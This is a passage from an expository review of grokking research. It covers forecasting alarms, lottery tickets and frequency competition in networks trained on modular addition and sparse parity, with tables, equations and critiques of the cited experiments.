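Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tested an alarm on both kinds of run. At each step, they recorded the probabilities that a transformer gave to the right answers for 100 training pairs. They fitted a linear rule to how these probabilities changed over short windows of training. When the rule fits badly, the network's behaviour is changing in a new way. The main alarm goes off when the rule's error exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two windows in a row.

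The test used unseen seeds, with five runs that grokked and twelve that did not:

| Alarm rule | Alarms in runs that grokked | Alarms in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 |
| 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 |
| 20 times baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 |

The main rule warned of grokking a median of 1,068 steps ahead, but it also went off in half of the runs that didn't grok. On another four seeds, it missed every grokking run. In the paper's headline result, the score behind the alarm ranked a grokking run above a non-grokking one 93 percent of the time, but this doesn't help much if no single threshold works for every seed.

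The total size of the weights separated the two kinds of run even better, with a figure of 98 percent on a similar set of runs. This may be an artefact, because the counts suggest that the runs that grokked and those that didn't had different weight decays, and weight decay directly changes the size of the weights. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) has a similar limitation, since its comparison runs have no weight decay. Wang and colleagues also stopped every run after 6,000 steps, so some of the false alarms may have been early warnings of slow grokking.

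*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) argues that earlier work, including that of Notsawo and colleagues, never scored its signals as forecasts. Howe did this for 466 grokking runs, counting a forecaster as usable only if it raised an alarm in at most 5 percent of the runs that never generalized. On image classification, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on unseen seeds, or 60 percent of the grokking delay. It failed on runs with altered training, such as those that held the size of the weights fixed.

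On the arithmetic tasks, no forecaster met the 5 percent limit. Some runs that were unable to generalize had formed much of the right internal structure, and they showed stronger signs of progress than successful runs did before grokking. Another signal gave 34,200 steps of warning in an earlier test, but on new runs it mainly detected Howe's changes to the training.

Howe had more success with small language models. Thirty transformers with identical settings learned to continue repeated sequences after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. Each first developed an attention head that attends to the previous symbol, and the order in which the runs developed this head almost exactly matched the order in which they learned the task. The head gave a median warning of 975 steps. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but only 50 steps ahead. Howe used half of the runs to set a prediction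 interval 300 steps wide, which contained the actual time for all 15 other runs.

The head did not appear in ten runs whose training data contained no repetition, so it gave no false alarms. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous symbol was useful for reasons other than continuing repeated sequences. The head appeared in all ten runs that could not learn to continue such sequences, giving a false alarm in each. These false alarms stopped when Howe also required a small improvement in copying at the same checkpoint.

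## Experiments on the starting weights: lottery tickets and surviving frequencies

Every training run starts from a random draw of weights. That draw might explain why one seed groks sooner than another, or why one network learns frequency 17 and another learns frequency 16. Researchers have tested this by altering the starting weights.

Papers on the subject use the word "lottery" for two different ideas. In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large random network contains a small subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that does about as well as the whole network when trained alone from its original starting weights. He et al. use "winning ticket" for a frequency instead. In their account, each neuron starts with a mixture of all frequencies, and the one whose phases happen to be best aligned comes to dominate the neuron.

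Frankle and Carbin's ticket is a set of connections that researchers usually identify after training, while a frequency's head start is in the values of the starting weights, which they can measure before training. A network could have either without the other, so the two ideas need separate evidence.

### Frequencies with a head start

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether the starting embeddings predict which frequencies a network will use. They trained perceptrons on 80 percent of the addition table modulo 59, with a weight decay of 0.5. Each network concatenates two embeddings of length 128 and passes them through two hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

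Random embeddings contain a little of every frequency. If E_n is the embedding of the number n, the signal of frequency k is

$$\text{signal}(k)=\Big\|\sum_{n=0}^{p-1}e^{-2\pi i kn/p}\,E_n\Big\|^2.$$

The signal of frequency k is large when the embeddings rise and fall k times as n runs from 0 to p − 1. At the start of training, all 29 frequencies have similar signals. For random embeddings of this length, the standard deviation of the signals is only about 9 percent of their mean, so most head starts are small. By the end, three to five frequencies have large signals, and Ding and colleagues say that these frequencies survived. The rest have almost no signal.

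They drew ten starting embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, with new weights in the other layers and a new training split every time. The share of the 50 runs in which a frequency survived had a correlation of 0.85 with that frequency's initial signal.

The correlation overstates how predictable single runs are, because averaging over 50 runs removes most of the random variation between them. With four survivors out of 29, an average frequency survives in 14 percent of runs. If the strongest frequencies survived in, say, 40 percent of runs, survival rates could correlate strongly with the signal even though those frequencies usually died out.

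A correlation also can't show that the signal itself makes a frequency survive, so Ding and colleagues raised or lowered the signal of one frequency in a starting embedding, left the others alone and then trained as usual. A frequency raised far above the rest survived in nearly every run, and one lowered far below the average rarely did. A large enough difference in starting signal therefore largely determines whether a frequency survives, but random initialization seldom produces one that large.

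In another test, they built embeddings in which two frequencies had substantial signals and the other 27 had almost none (0.000001). The stronger of the two always survived. The weaker one survived more often when its signal was closer in strength to the stronger one's. But in some networks, frequencies that had started near zero also grew and survived.

Ding and colleagues also measured how each signal changed during the first few training steps, which they call its initial gradient. Weight decay made all the signals shrink, and those that shrank least were more likely to survive. A linear classifier that used the initial signal and the initial gradient predicted survival with 83.8 percent accuracy. But when three to five of 29 frequencies survive, always predicting that a frequency will die out is right 83 to 90 percent of the time. The paper doesn't report this baseline, and the classifier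 may have added little unless its test set had a more equal mix of survivors and non-survivors.

### Why networks keep several circles

A perfect clock needs only one frequency, but when Ding and colleagues removed all frequencies except one, the network could not do the task. With two frequencies, the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero.

The size of the right answer's lead helps explain this. The table shows the lead over the best wrong answer for pure clock logits with p = 59, where each circle adds at most 1 to a logit:

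| Frequencies | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.03 |
| 1 and 13 | 0.34 |
| 3, 17 and 44 | 1.06 |

A network can make up for a small lead by scaling up its logits, but this requires larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. A third circle gives a clear lead with a smaller penalty.

The table also suggests that two circles can be enough if their frequencies complement each other, and an appendix to the paper confirms that two can be enough. Ding and colleagues first trained a network normally and noted the two strongest frequencies at the end. They then removed all frequencies except those two from the starting embedding and trained again. The loss fell sooner than in the normal run, to about 10⁻⁷. When they kept two randomly chosen frequencies instead, training was more difficult and the network ended up with at least three circles. When they kept only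 the strongest frequency, others reappeared during training and the network ended up with four.

Ding and colleagues conclude that the starting embedding strongly influences which circles a network learns. But they picked the successful pair of frequencies from a trained network, so the pair may have done well because its frequencies complement each other, as 1 and 13 do, rather than because they started with large signals. A fairer test would pick the pair with the largest initial signals.

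Longer embeddings and larger moduli led to more surviving circles, and stronger weight decay led to fewer. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network did not generalize.

### What the embedding leaves to chance

The starting embedding only partly determines which frequencies survive. If it fully determined them, each frequency would survive in all 50 runs from that embedding or in none, but survival rates rise gradually with the signal. The rest of the outcome must depend on the weights in the other layers and on the training split. Ding and colleagues changed both at once, so their experiment can't separate the two effects.

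Sager and colleagues kept the train-test split fixed and trained perceptrons full batch on addition modulo 31, so seeds differed only in their starting weights. The logits of two such networks had a correlation of about 0.45, partly because both networks favoured the right answers. The starting weights alone can therefore change a network's logits considerably. They hardly affected how many neurons the solution used, which depended much more on the learning rule.

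In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) trained perceptrons on addition modulo 53 and gave all 53 numbers the same starting embedding. Every frequency therefore started with a signal of exactly zero in the embedding, yet the networks still learned. Any head start for a frequency had to come from the other layers or from the training split. When they instead kept the embeddings random and set all the other weights to one constant value, the networks did not learn.

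Networks may not need to change their embeddings. Ding and colleagues froze the random embeddings and trained only the later layers. The loss on unseen pairs dropped sharply once the embeddings were longer than the modulus. At that length, a random embedding almost certainly contains a perfect circle of every frequency, meaning that one weighted sum of its coordinates gives the cosine and another gives the sine. (Each sum must match p values using d adjustable weights, so an exact match exists when d is at least p.) Salah and Yevick, however, found that freezing the embeddings suppressed grokking. Embedding length might explain the difference, but the two experiments also differed in other settings.

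### How to find a grokked ticket

The other kind of lottery ticket is a set of connections. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, a paper they revised in 2025, tested whether the right connections remove the delay. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Record the network's starting weights, then train it until it has generalized.
2. Rank its weights by absolute size and mark the smallest 60 percent for removal. The resulting list of which connections to keep and which to remove is the mask.
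3. Go back to the recorded starting weights and apply the mask.
4. Train the remaining connections.

In an invented example with five connections, the two with the largest final weights stay:

| Connection | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Weight after grokking | 0.9 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Ticket's starting weight | 0.3 | removed | 0.1 | removed | removed |

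The ticket contains none of the trained values, but it still reflects training because those values determined which connections stayed.

Minegishi and colleagues call a subnetwork a grokked ticket if they chose its connections after the full network had generalized. In their main experiment, they trained a perceptron with 48 hidden neurons on addition modulo 67, with a weight decay of 1. The perceptron adds the embeddings of the two input numbers. The dataset has 2,211 pairs, the number of ways to choose two different numbers below 67, so no pair also appears in reverse order. They trained on 40 percent of these pairs.

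They measured the delay as the ratio t_gen/t_mem, where t_gen is the step at which accuracy on unseen pairs passes 95 percent and t_mem is the step at which training accuracy does.

For the grokked ticket, the two accuracy curves rose almost together. The same happened in a transformer and on several other tasks, including other modular operations and handwritten digit recognition. The ratio was lowest when the researchers removed 70 percent of the connections. Removing 90 percent left too few for the network to generalize.

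Memorization slowed down as the researchers removed more connections, which can also lower the ratio. But the grokked tickets generalized sooner in absolute terms too, so slower memorization isn't the whole explanation.

### Controls for weight size and sparsity

Making a ticket removes 60 percent of the weights, which leaves the network with fewer connections and a smaller total weight size, in addition to selecting which connections remain. Some theories attribute the delay to large weights.

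To test the effect of weight size, Minegishi and colleagues kept all the connections but shrank every starting weight by the same factor, so that the full network's norm matched the ticket's. They did this once for the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) and once for the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values). Both networks generalized much later than the ticket.

To test the effect of sparsity, they removed the same share of connections without using a trained network, either at random or with one of three established methods that choose connections before training. All of these sparse networks did worse than the full one. Randomly removing connections also lowers the weight norm, so small weights and few connections together probably don't explain the ticket's success.

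The timing of step 2 also mattered. Minegishi and colleagues made a new mask every 2,000 epochs and trained a ticket from each. Tickets from masks made before about epoch 25,000 did not generalize fully, and their accuracy followed the full network's accuracy at the time the mask was made. Tickets from later masks generalized fully with little delay. The mask changed fastest between epochs 16,000 and 20,000, when the full network's accuracy on unseen pairs also rose most steeply.

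Minegishi and colleagues conclude that good structure drives generalization. The results for early tickets are consistent with this, but also with the possibility that a mask can only pass on what the full network has already learned.

### What the mask gives away

Minegishi and colleagues chose the connections using the finished solution, so the ticket may succeed because of the mask rather than the starting weights. These experiments therefore don't show that the starting weights had determined the outcome.

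The masks do contain part of the solution. In a network that has generalized, the weights from the 67 input numbers to a neuron form a wave. Removing the smallest weights deletes those near the wave's zero crossings and keeps those near its peaks and troughs. This leaves a periodic pattern in the mask, which Minegishi and colleagues show in their plots. None of the methods that choose connections before training produced such a pattern. The ticket's weights were also clearly periodic by epoch 2,000, when the full network's weights still looked random.

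A direct test would keep the mask but draw new starting weights. If the new network generalized just as early, the starting weights would not matter much. If it grokked late or not at all, early generalization would depend on combining the mask with the original weights. The controls for norm and sparsity don't test this, because they change or remove the mask and keep weights from the original draw.

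*Let Me Grok for You* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) notes that finding a grokked ticket requires first training the same network from the same starting weights until it generalizes, so the ticket can't save any training time.

Minegishi and colleagues also tested whether pruning (removing connections) can produce generalization without any change to the weights. They used a method called edge-popup, which gives every connection a score. The network uses only the connections with the highest scores, and training adjusts the scores instead of the weights. The table shows average accuracy on unseen pairs:

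| Epoch | Weight decay | Pruning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 53% | 68% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 80% | 96% |
| 1,400 | 100% | 84% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 92% | 100% |

Pruning alone reached 92 percent, so the network must have contained a subnetwork that generalized well. A memorizing network can therefore contain most of a general solution, which agrees with the gradual circuit formation that Nanda and colleagues observed. But the experiment started from weights that had already memorized the training set, so it doesn't show that the solution was there before training.

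Pruning was ahead of weight decay only at the first of these checkpoints, and by epoch 1,000 it was well behind. Combining the two gave an early lead but no clear advantage after that.

When Minegishi and colleagues removed 81 percent of the connections, the grokked ticket generalized fully without weight decay. They infer that weight decay helps a network find the right connections and is unnecessary once it has them.

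### Lucky neurons in sparse parity

The missing test, with new starting weights, exists for a different task, sparse parity. Each input is a list of n numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to find out which k are relevant, and for n = 50 and k = 5 there are 2,118,760 possibilities. Knowing four of the five relevant numbers doesn't help to predict the label, because the fifth can still reverse it.

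Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, treat learning this task as a search in which more tickets raise the chance of winning. They prove an upper limit on the chance of success for training with slightly noisy gradients. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it is

$$\delta\lesssim\frac{2\,r\,T\,m}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where r is the number of weights, T the number of training steps and m the number of examples. Doubling any of these three doubles the limit, so a wider network can in principle make up for less data or less time. (For networks of the size they trained, the limit is far above 1, so it shows the form of the trade-off but doesn't predict success rates.)

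They then trained about 200,000 networks with one hidden layer, with 50 runs for most settings. A run succeeded if its error on unseen examples fell to 10 percent or less within 100,000 steps. Wider networks succeeded more often, apart from small exceptions that chance could explain. For some training set sizes, the success rate went from 0 to 100 percent as the width increased. At some widths, the success rate fell before rising again as the training set grew.

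Edelman and colleagues attribute the benefit of width to lucky neurons, whose starting weights happen to fall on relevant inputs. In one version of the experiment, each neuron starts with nonzero weights on just two randomly chosen inputs. With n = 50 inputs, of which k = 5 are relevant, the chance that both are relevant is 10 in 1,225, or 0.8 percent. A network with 100 neurons has a 56 percent chance of containing at least one lucky neuron, and a network with 1,000 neurons is almost certain to. If the lucky neurons do most of the learning, seeds should matter a lot in narrow networks and very little in wide ones.

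To test this, they trained a network with 100 neurons on the task and kept only the five neurons with the largest final weights. They reset these five to their starting weights and retrained them several times, with different random examples. The small network learned quickly, but most runs did much worse when they drew new starting weights for the five neurons.

The experiment by Edelman and colleagues is better evidence for the importance of the starting weights than the grokked ticket is. They also used the finished network to choose what to keep, but they kept whole neurons. Before training, the neurons in a layer differ only in their weights, so knowing which five were kept gives no information about the task once the weights are redrawn. The five neurons' advantage must therefore have come from their original weights, and it persisted when the training examples changed.

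The result may not carry over to grokking. The network in this test saw new examples at every step, so it had no fixed training set to memorize and no delay between memorization and generalization. Also, each starting weight in modular addition contributes to many frequencies, so a lucky start may depend less on a few neurons.

### Competing subnetworks

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied sparse parity with a fixed training set, which does produce grokking. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples, with n = 40 and k = 3. At each stage, they looked for the smallest group of neurons that gave the same predictions as the whole network, adding neurons in order of the size of their incoming weights.

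This group was large while the network only memorized, and it shrank by orders of magnitude when accuracy on unseen examples jumped. It ended up with six neurons in three of the five seeds and eight in the other two. The three relevant inputs have eight combinations of 1 and −1, so eight neurons can each recognize one. Merrill and colleagues also give a construction with six neurons, and they suspect that the networks use a variant of these solutions. A solution with four neurons also exists, but none of the five networks learned it.

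The researchers describe grokking as a competition between this sparse subnetwork and the dense remainder of the network. Shortly before test accuracy jumped, the weights of the sparse subnetwork's few neurons grew rapidly, while those of the other neurons slowly decayed. Once the network had generalized, the other neurons alone could no longer reproduce its predictions.

Until shortly before the jump, the average size of the winning neurons' weights was about the same as that of the remaining neurons and of a random group of equal size. This is compatible with the idea of lucky neurons, because a neuron in Edelman and colleagues' account is lucky when its weights point to the right inputs, which the total size of the weights doesn't measure. Similarly, Ding and colleagues measured how strongly the embeddings vary at one particular frequency, which can be high even when their total size is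 average.

Sager and colleagues found a similar concentration in modular addition, but showed that it isn't necessary for generalization. They measured how evenly the outgoing weights were spread over the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. The spread was almost perfectly even when the network had just fitted its training pairs. By the time accuracy on unseen pairs reached 95 percent, the spread was as uneven as if only 59 to 67 percent of the neurons were in use.

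They then changed the learning rule so that every neuron's gradient had the same size. The network still grokked, but it used nearly all of its neurons equally, and it was right on 97.6 percent of unseen pairs, compared with 99.8 percent before. The sparse subnetwork in ordinary training is therefore partly a product of the learning rule. Some neurons get gradients too small to offset weight decay, so they fall out of use. The starting weights may influence which neurons this happens to, but a network can generalize without losing neurons this way.

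### Rescaled and shifted starting weights

A simpler experiment is to multiply all the starting weights by the same factor, which leaves the relative strength of the frequencies unchanged. Salah and Yevick found that the grokking delay grew almost linearly with this factor. Networks that started with large weights had to shrink them before grokking.

Sager and colleagues scaled the starting weights by factors from 0.5 to 4. The scale seemed to have more effect on when the networks generalized than on what they learned. Whatever the factor, the values in the trained embeddings formed two clusters, near 0.4 and −0.4. This is a coarse measure, however, because two networks with different frequencies could have the same clusters. The scale also made little difference to the number of neurons in use.

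Salah and Yevick also shifted the starting weights so that all of them were positive. With weights between 0.4 and 0.8 instead of between −0.2 and 0.2, the network learned more slowly overall and took longer to fit its training pairs, but the grokking delay, the gap between fitting those pairs and generalizing, was shorter. With weights between 1.6 and 2.0, accuracy on unseen pairs stayed much lower.

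Smaller starting weights can shorten the delay before grokking, but the delay must also have another cause. Xu and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 113, using a quarter of the table for training. They searched over 15 starting scales together with the learning rate and weight decay, and chose the combination that generalized soonest. The network still grokked late, though choosing the best scale should have removed the delay if large starting weights were its only cause.

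Xu and colleagues suspected the embeddings, and compared four ways of representing the numbers:

| Representation | Delay |
|---|---|
| a separate symbol for each number | clear |
| embeddings from an OpenAI text model | clear |
| binary digits | gradual improvement |
| cosines and sines at seven frequencies | none |

With the cosines and sines, the network fitted its training pairs and generalized at the same time. These inputs place the numbers on seven ready-made circles, so the network only has to combine them. This suggests that forming the circles accounts for much of the delay in ordinary training, although the comparison isn't perfectly controlled because each representation had its own best learning rate and weight decay. Binary digits removed the sharp jump for addition but not for multiplication, so a representation has to suit the task.

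### Embeddings from a weaker network

Good embeddings are easy to write down for modular addition because researchers know the solution. For other tasks, Xu and colleagues propose learning them with a small network first, a method they call GrokTransfer:

1. Train a small, weak network until it does reasonably well on unseen pairs.
2. Take its embeddings, which form a table A with one short row per number.
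3. Multiply A by a random table B to get embeddings long enough for the large network.
4. Train the large network, including both A and B.

In one test, the weak network had 4-dimensional embeddings and 16 hidden neurons, while the large one had 128-dimensional embeddings and 512 neurons per layer. Transferring the embeddings nearly eliminated the delay. This also worked when the large network was an eight-layer transformer, even though the weak perceptron had reached only 30 percent accuracy on unseen pairs when its embeddings were taken. Training both networks took 74 seconds in total, compared with 393 seconds for training the transformer from scratch.

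The transfer helps only if the weak network has started to generalize. Xu and colleagues transferred embeddings from eight points in its training, between epochs 100 and 2,000. The better the weak network did on unseen pairs, the better the large one did after the transfer. Minegishi and colleagues' early tickets failed in much the same way. In both experiments, something the first network has learned speeds up the second, so neither shows how much depends on the random starting weights.

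A grokked ticket keeps the positions of important connections but discards their trained values, while GrokTransfer keeps the trained values of one layer and starts everything else at random. GrokTransfer also works between networks with different designs, which a grokked ticket can't do because its mask refers to the individual connections of one network.

Xu and colleagues analyze a simpler task to show why a partial solution can be enough. Each input has 80,000 numbers, and the label is the product of the first two, which are each 1 or −1. The rest are weak noise. The first two numbers have four combinations, and a good network needs a neuron for each. A weak network with three neurons can be right at most 75 percent of the time. At that accuracy, it has learned three of the four combinations, and which three depends on its starting weights.

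In ordinary training on 400 examples, a network with 2,048 neurons fitted its training set by the fifth epoch and began to generalize around the 80th. Xu and colleagues prove that a large network that uses the three-neuron network's weights as its embedding will very probably fit the training set and generalize after a single training step. Any three of the four combinations are enough, so it doesn't matter which three the weak network happens to get. The transfer fails if the weak network has just one neuron, because the one number it passes on can't separate the two labels.

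## Theory of which frequency wins

Experiments by Ding et al. showed that frequencies that start strong tend to survive, but not how training makes a frequency with a small initial advantage win. He et al. derive this for a simpler network without trainable embeddings. Each number has its own input (one-hot encoding), so every neuron has p input weights, one per number, and p output weights, one per possible answer.

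### Magnitude, phase and misalignment

Any list of p weights is a constant plus a sum of waves, one for each frequency. In a single neuron, the input weight for the number j and the output weight for the answer j are

$$\theta(j)=\alpha_0+\sum_k\alpha_k\cos(w_kj+\varphi_k),\qquad \xi(j)=\beta_0+\sum_k\beta_k\cos(w_kj+\psi_k),$$

where w_k is 2πk/p. The magnitudes α_k and β_k are the heights of the waves, and the phases φ_k and ψ_k determine where their peaks are. (Here α has nothing to do with the attention rate.) The winner is the frequency that dominates the neuron after training.

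The peaks have to be in the right places for a neuron to be useful. If a neuron's input wave peaks at 3, it responds most strongly to 3 + 3, so its output wave should peak at 6. In general, the output phase should be twice the input phase. The misalignment measures how far off it is:

$$D=2\varphi-\psi.$$

With p = 23 and frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 0.27 radians apart. A misalignment of 0.2 radians shifts the output peak less than one number from the correct position, and a misalignment of 1.5 radians shifts it five or six.

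An angle of 6.08 radians is equivalent to about −0.2 radians, so misalignment should be measured the shorter way around the circle, as the smaller of D and 2π − D. The paper's main text has "max" in this definition, but the appendix has "min". He and colleagues must mean "min", because "max" would make a perfectly aligned frequency count as the most misaligned.

### The growth equations

When all the weights are small, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability. Neurons then have almost no effect on one another's gradients. Waves of different frequencies don't affect one another either, because their product averages to zero over the p numbers. For a quadratic activation, which squares each neuron's input, every frequency in every neuron therefore follows its own three equations:

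$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=p\,\alpha^2\cos D,\qquad \frac{dD}{dt}=-p\Big(4\beta+\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\Big)\sin D.$$

(The main text has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but the derivation in the appendix gives a plus.)

Under the first two equations, a well-aligned wave grows, and the larger it is, the faster it grows. Under the third, its phases move toward alignment. If a wave starts more than 90 degrees out of alignment, the cosine is negative, so the wave shrinks until its phases come within 90 degrees of alignment, and then it grows.

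Take a neuron with two equally strong frequencies, one with a misalignment of 0.2 and the other with 1.5. The cosines are 0.98 and 0.07, so the first frequency starts growing about 14 times as fast. Solving the equations shows what happens next:

| Growth of first output wave | Growth of second output wave | Misalignment of second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × | 1 × | 1.5 |
| 2 × | 1.5 × | 0.2 |
| 10 × | 3.1 × | 0.02 |
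| 100 × | 4.2 × | 0.007 |

The second frequency is almost aligned by the time the first has doubled, but it never catches up, because a frequency grows faster as it gets larger. The frequencies don't affect each other in these equations, so "competition" here refers only to which one grows large first.

The two frequencies are more closely matched than the factor of 14 suggests. On its own, the second frequency would take only about 18 percent longer to reach a large size. Since the time needed is inversely proportional to the starting magnitude, the second frequency would have won if its starting magnitude had been 20 percent larger in both layers. With ordinary Gaussian starting weights, the magnitudes within one neuron have a standard deviation of about half their mean, so a frequency that starts larger probably often beats one that is better aligned.

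### What He and colleagues prove

Their corollary assumes that all frequencies in a neuron start with the same magnitude κ in both layers and with random phases, which removes the effect of magnitude. The frequency with the smallest misalignment then wins with high probability. It exceeds all others by a given factor within a time at most on the order of log(p)/(pκ), so halving the starting weights doubles this upper bound.

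The proof first shows that a frequency that starts better aligned than another stays at least as large. It then shows that the ratio of the winner to the runner-up keeps growing.

The corollary also assumes a quadratic activation, training on the complete addition table, infinitely small training steps and no weight decay. It applies to the simplified equations, which are exact only in the limit of vanishing starting weights. This limit matters because a frequency may have to grow a lot before it dominates. With p = 23, a neuron has 11 frequencies, and the two smallest of 11 random misalignments are typically about 0.26 and 0.52. By the growth equations, the winner has to grow roughly 500-fold before it is ten times as large as the runner-up. Starting from 0.02, a magnitude used in some of the paper's experiments, it would reach 10, and the weights would no longer be small. Unequal starting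 magnitudes usually make one frequency dominate sooner, but the corollary doesn't cover them. In He and colleagues' simulations, larger starting magnitudes and smaller misalignments both led to larger waves after the same training time, as expected.

### How much carries over to ReLU

The main experiments by He and colleagues use ReLU, and their networks also end up with one dominant frequency per neuron and output phases twice the input phases. To justify analyzing the quadratic case, they replaced ReLU in a trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with x², x⁴ and the absolute value, but fell to about 4 percent, chance level, with x and x³. The trained weights evidently rely on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, as the quadratic function does.

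This swap shows that the finished solution works with either function, but not that training would proceed the same way. Quadratic networks often train badly because a few well-aligned neurons outgrow the others and dominate the output.

For ReLU itself, He and colleagues prove a weaker result than the corollary. For a neuron that already has a single frequency k, they calculate how strongly the next training step pushes on other frequencies. The push on the multiple rk falls off as 1/r². In the output weights, the push at 2k is a fifth as strong as the push at k. The input weights are affected only at odd multiples, such as 3k and 5k. (The printed proposition states the odd-multiple rule for the output weights, but the proof and the plots show it for the input weights.) So a ReLU neuron with one frequency mostly keeps it, but the result doesn't show which frequency wins when a neuron starts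 with several.

The same calculation suggests that the leakage flattens the input wave towards a square one. In an aligned neuron, the push on an input weight is proportional to |sin u| cos u, where u is that weight's angle on the wave. The push is therefore zero at the peak and largest halfway down the side. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found square-like input weights in trained ReLU networks. Over 40 seeds, hand-built ReLU networks were more accurate with square input waves than with cosines at every width tested. With a quadratic activation, cosines were better.

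### From one neuron to the whole network

The growth equations determine which frequency wins in each neuron, and they imply that a wide network will almost certainly learn every frequency. Each neuron starts with its own random phases, so each of the 11 frequencies for p = 23 should win in about one neuron in 11. In a network with 512 neurons, that is 46 or 47 neurons per frequency, and the chance that a particular frequency wins nowhere is (10/11)^512, or less than one in 10²¹. He et al. found all 11 frequencies, as expected. A different seed changes which neurons learn each frequency but leaves the set the same.

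A network with ten neurons would typically have six or seven of the 11 frequencies, and which ones would depend on the seed. On average, a network needs about 33 neurons before every frequency has won in at least one of them.

This account can't explain why networks with trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer keep only a few frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* doesn't explain this result either.

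A plausible reason is that a shared embedding links the competition between frequencies in different neurons. If some neurons strengthen frequency 5 in the embedding table, it also becomes stronger in the input to every other neuron and grows faster in those neurons too. A second hidden layer creates a similar link, since all its neurons receive input from the same first layer. Small differences between frequencies could then spread through the whole network instead of averaging out. Weight decay would remove the weaker frequencies, and the network can work without them because the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of p. Ding and colleagues' results fit this account, since all frequencies survived in their networks without weight decay. But nobody has derived growth equations for a shared embedding and shown that they lead to the observed number of frequencies.

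### The largest margin

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) instead ignore how training proceeds and look for the finished network with the largest margin. The margin is the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer, for the pair of inputs where this lead is smallest. Scaling up all the weights increases the lead, so they compare networks whose weights have the same total size.

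They prove what the best network looks like for a quadratic activation, the complete addition table and at least 4(p − 1) neurons. The a and b inputs have separate weights, with phases φ_a and φ_b. In any network with the largest possible margin:

- each neuron has a single frequency, and its output phase is φ_a + φ_b;
- every frequency occurs in at least one neuron.

A network can fit the data without such a structure. Morwani and colleagues also construct one that stores each sum separately, using two neurons per pair of inputs. It gets every sum right and has no preferred frequencies, but its margin is smaller.

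An earlier theorem provides the link to training. It states that as a weight penalty shrinks to zero, the best solutions under that penalty approach the largest margin. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds one of these solutions, but in practice training came close. With p = 71 and 500 neurons, each quadratic neuron had almost exactly one frequency, and the neurons were spread nearly evenly over the 35 frequencies. ReLU networks had a similar spread, but the strongest frequency accounted for only about 90 percent of the variation in a neuron's input weights. This is between a pure wave (100 percent) and a square wave (81 percent), as expected from the flattening.

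The proof measures the network's total size by cubing the length of each neuron's weight vector and adding up the cubes. A quadratic neuron multiplies two input weights by one output weight, so halving all its weights cuts its contribution to an eighth. Replacing one neuron with eight half-sized copies leaves both the output and the sum of cubes unchanged. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squares, which would double, so it favours a few large neurons. That could make a quadratic network less likely to use every frequency. Halving a ReLU neuron's weights cuts its contribution to a quarter, so four half-sized copies leave both the output and the sum of squares unchanged. This may be why ordinary weight decay was enough in the ReLU experiments.

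He and colleagues point out a connection between the two theories. While the weights are small, lowering the usual loss is equivalent to raising the average margin, which is the right answer's lead over the average of all answers. For a quadratic neuron, its contribution to this average is proportional to

$$\sum_k\alpha_k^2\,\beta_k\cos D_k.$$

The growth equations are gradient ascent on this sum. The sum also explains why a neuron ends up with one frequency. If a neuron of fixed size splits its weights equally between two aligned frequencies, each term shrinks to 0.35 of its full value, so the total is 0.71, compared with 1 for a single frequency. Any single frequency can reach this maximum, so the starting weights determine which one the neuron learns.

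Morwani and colleagues extend the theorem to other groups, including the shuffles of five objects. The network with the largest margin again uses every useful representation, if it has at least 1,190 neurons. Chughtai and colleagues' networks had only 128. When Morwani and colleagues trained a network with 2,000 neurons, the larger representations had the most neurons. This supports Wu and colleagues' suggestion that the smaller networks had too few neurons to learn the 6 × 6 representation, although the wider network also had a different activation function and weight penalty.

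### Writing the weights down

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, had already given explicit formulas for such weights. The formulas describe the same kind of neurons as Morwani and colleagues' theorem, with input phases drawn at random. At the right answer, the useful terms from N neurons all have the same sign and add up to N/2. The unwanted terms have random signs, so their total grows only as the square root of N. Quadrupling the number of neurons therefore doubles the right answer's lead relative to the unwanted terms.

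The formulas use every frequency, and a wider network repeats the frequencies with new phases. The networks Gromov trained came close to this solution, even without weight decay. Their output phases clustered around the sum of the input phases, more tightly with AdamW than with plain gradient descent. They also needed fewer neurons than the formulas, because their learned phases cancel better than random ones. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the formulas to sums of more than two numbers and reports similar periodic weights in a trained network that adds four numbers modulo 11.

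Using all the frequencies is efficient as well as possible. He and colleagues built networks with a fixed budget of 128 neurons for p = 23 and varied only the number of frequencies:

| Frequencies | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
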